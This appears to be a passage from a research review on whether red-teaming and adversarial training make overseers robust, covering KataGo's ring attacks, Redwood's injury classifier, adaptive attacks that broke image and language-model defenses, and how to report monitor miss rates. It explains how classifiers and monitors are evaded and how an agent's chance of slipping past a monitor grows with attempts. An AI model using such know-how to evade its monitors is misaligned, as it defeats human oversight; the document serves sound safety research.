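Defending the Go program KataGo against a known attack was easy and worked well, but the defense did much less against an attacker that could adapt. In the gift attack, for example, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, a weakness that training on ring positions had not fixed. More search helps, but the original attack still won most of its games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware.

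The vision transformer result makes the network architecture an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program trains only against copies of itself and so never faces a strategy it wouldn't use. Overseers trained on the output of a single generator could have the same problem.

### A safety classifier trained on its own failures

The 26-minute figure in the opening example comes from *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, in which Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried to build a text classifier that almost never fails. A language model continued short story excerpts by one sentence, and the classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. The researchers first trained the classifier on labeled stories. Contractors then wrote passages that described injuries but still got past the classifier, and the researchers retrained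 it on these. They also retrained it on automatic paraphrases of the passages, and on passages that contractors wrote with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

The classifier became harder to red-team. The average time to find a failure rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it. Later versions also missed fewer of the passages written to fool the other versions.

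The average error did not improve. On ordinary text, every version missed two or three of 2,447 injurious passages. This test could hardly have detected an improvement, because two misses are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. The miss rate was also low in large part because the threshold was very cautious. The classifier blocked anything it rated more than about 0.2% likely to be injurious, including roughly a quarter of harmless passages.

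The classifier's worst case also remained bad. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Redwood Research called its original announcement too positive. In about 40 minutes, one researcher wrote a continuation beginning "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly" that the classifier rated only 0.10% likely to be injurious. The contractors had rarely written anything so blatant. They were told to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier was trained on those.

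Redwood Research also suspects that the classifier had learned to recognize signs of the contractors' attacks. If so, the doubled search time partly measures how well it detects attacks from that one group. The team doesn't think the project proves that the approach fails, because it used small models and retrained them only once while collecting examples with the tool.

### Defenses that passed their authors' tests

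Research on image classifiers has the longest record of searches that found no weakness where later searches found one. The attacker tries to make the classifier mislabel an image by changing it so slightly that a person would barely notice. The attacker usually searches for such a change by taking many small steps along the gradient, the direction in pixel values that increases the classifier's error fastest.

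Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses accepted at one leading conference. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless, for example by first passing the image through a cleaning step with no usable derivative. An attack that follows the gradient then gets lost, though the images that fool the classifier still exist. If $g$ is the cleaning step and $f$ the classifier, the cleaned image looks almost like the original, so $g(x)\approx x$. The attacker can therefore treat the derivative of $g$ as 1 and use

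$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

Athalye and colleagues used this and similar techniques to break six of the seven defenses completely and the seventh partly. One of the two remaining defenses, which trained the classifier on attacked images, still classified 47% of images correctly under attack. This defense was far from secure, but its original evaluation had been accurate.

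They also list signs that an attack is broken. For example, an attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed, so a success rate below 100% points to a fault in the attack. Red teams for monitors could run a similar check by first attacking a monitor they know is weak.

By 2020, nearly all researchers proposing new defenses tested them with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defense. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke all thirteen defenses they examined, using only well-known tools. Many researchers had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Their tests were probably also weaker because they had little reason to want their own defenses broken.

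Some adaptive attacks can now be automated, although Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that they couldn't be. Carlini and colleagues report in *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) that a group of AI agents broke 37% of real published image defenses and 87% of simpler ones written as exercises. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents doing their own attack research outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and it calls for this kind of automated attack to become the minimum standard for testing a defense.

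Much the same has happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defenses against adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers for most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

### Which number to report

A monitor can look reliable or unreliable depending on the attacker used to test it. Davies (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 20.8% depending on how strongly the attacker had been optimized, so either figure alone would mislead a developer.

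A better report would plot the miss rate against attack effort, starting with ordinary cases, and give the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) did something like this for nine image defenses by varying the attacker's strength. If there is room for only one number, it should be the miss rate under the strongest attack tried, along with how much effort that attack took and what the attacker knew, because even a 0% miss rate is nearly meaningless without those details.

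Recent papers on defenses for AI agents show the difference. *RATION* (2026) states that its adaptive attackers knew how the defense worked and could run the agent up to 200 times per task, so readers know that the result doesn't cover a more persistent attacker. *APEX* (2026) reports 0% attack success on two benchmarks. On another, the researchers tried an adaptive attack but left it out of the results because it hardly improved on the original attacks. They disclose this and say that a proper test would need stronger attacks, but someone who reads only the main results would miss it.

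The right level of red-teaming effort depends on what the overseer will face. For example, a judge that supplies the reward for 500 training steps, with 256 answers per step, gives the generator 128,000 scored attempts. Ten people making 50 attempts a day each would need 256 days to match that, and they couldn't adjust to every score as a generator can. For such a judge, the most informative red team is a trial training run with answers checked against ground truth.

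An agent may get far fewer attempts against a deployed monitor. If the monitor misses 1% of attempts and the agent can make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10%. At a miss rate of 20%, it is 89%. But if the first alarm ends the session, the agent must evade the monitor on its first attempt, so the chances stay at 1% and 20%. Developers can therefore limit an attacker's attempts by how they respond to alarms, and they should report that response along with the miss rate.

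Even a complete curve shows only how a monitor performs on synthetic attacks, because developers have no real examples of the harm they want to catch before deployment. According to AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), showing that these attacks represent real misbehavior is a difficult, unsolved problem. Red teams' findings need checking too, because the automated auditors that Rosu and Wang trained in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) at first learned to manufacture alarming results.

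A miss rate also describes only the activity that a monitor covers. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims, such as that monitors would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control and that they cover every internal use of the company's agents.

### Whether repeated red-teaming converges

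An optimistic view of red-teaming is that developers can find an overseer's failures, train on them and search again until nobody can find another with reasonable effort. This requires old fixes to hold, each fix to cover more than the attack that prompted it, and the search to keep finding the failures that remain.

Old fixes seem to hold fairly well. The nine rounds of Go didn't cycle the way GANs can. With modest search, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries. The text classifier also stayed resistant to earlier attacks.

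The fixes generalized poorly, however. Every adversary in the nine rounds used some form of the ring attack, varying the ring's size, its location or the stones inside it. A person who understands the trick can handle all these variants about equally well, but KataGo had to learn them almost one by one. If a weakness has 1,000 variants and each round removes ten, nine rounds leave 91% of them. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

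The search for attacks sometimes failed as well. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did rather badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat. A developer who stopped after round eight could easily have announced success. But the adversary from round nine beat all the earlier versions too, even when those versions searched extensively. Tseng and colleagues therefore think the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

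*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) extrapolates from many training runs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and concludes that image classifiers trained with current methods would still misclassify some attacked images even with infinite computation. People agreed with the original labels on only about 90% of the attacked images, because the labels no longer fit the rest. Zero errors is therefore the wrong target for that test, and probably for any red-team test that includes borderline cases.

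Results on monitors are more encouraging. Over three rounds of attack and defense at AISI, the highest miss rate fell from 67% to 6%, even though the red team was also improving. *Adversarial Training Makes Scheming Monitors Harder to Evade* (Merkelbach and Hobbhahn, 2026) found that adversarial training made a monitor substantially harder to deceive, even for attackers that weren't used in the training. The monitor generalized better than KataGo did, possibly because a language model already has some concept of deception before this training starts. But KataGo also looked well defended until somebody trained a new adversary, and three rounds are too few to tell whether a monitor's miss rate would keep falling.

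So far, the evidence supports a weaker claim, that repeated red-teaming makes failures harder to find. Contractors needed twice as long to fool the text classifier, and a separately trained Go adversary had almost no success once KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. This added difficulty helps against an attacker with few attempts, but it offers much less protection when the attacker is a generator in training, because the developer supplies the compute for the search.
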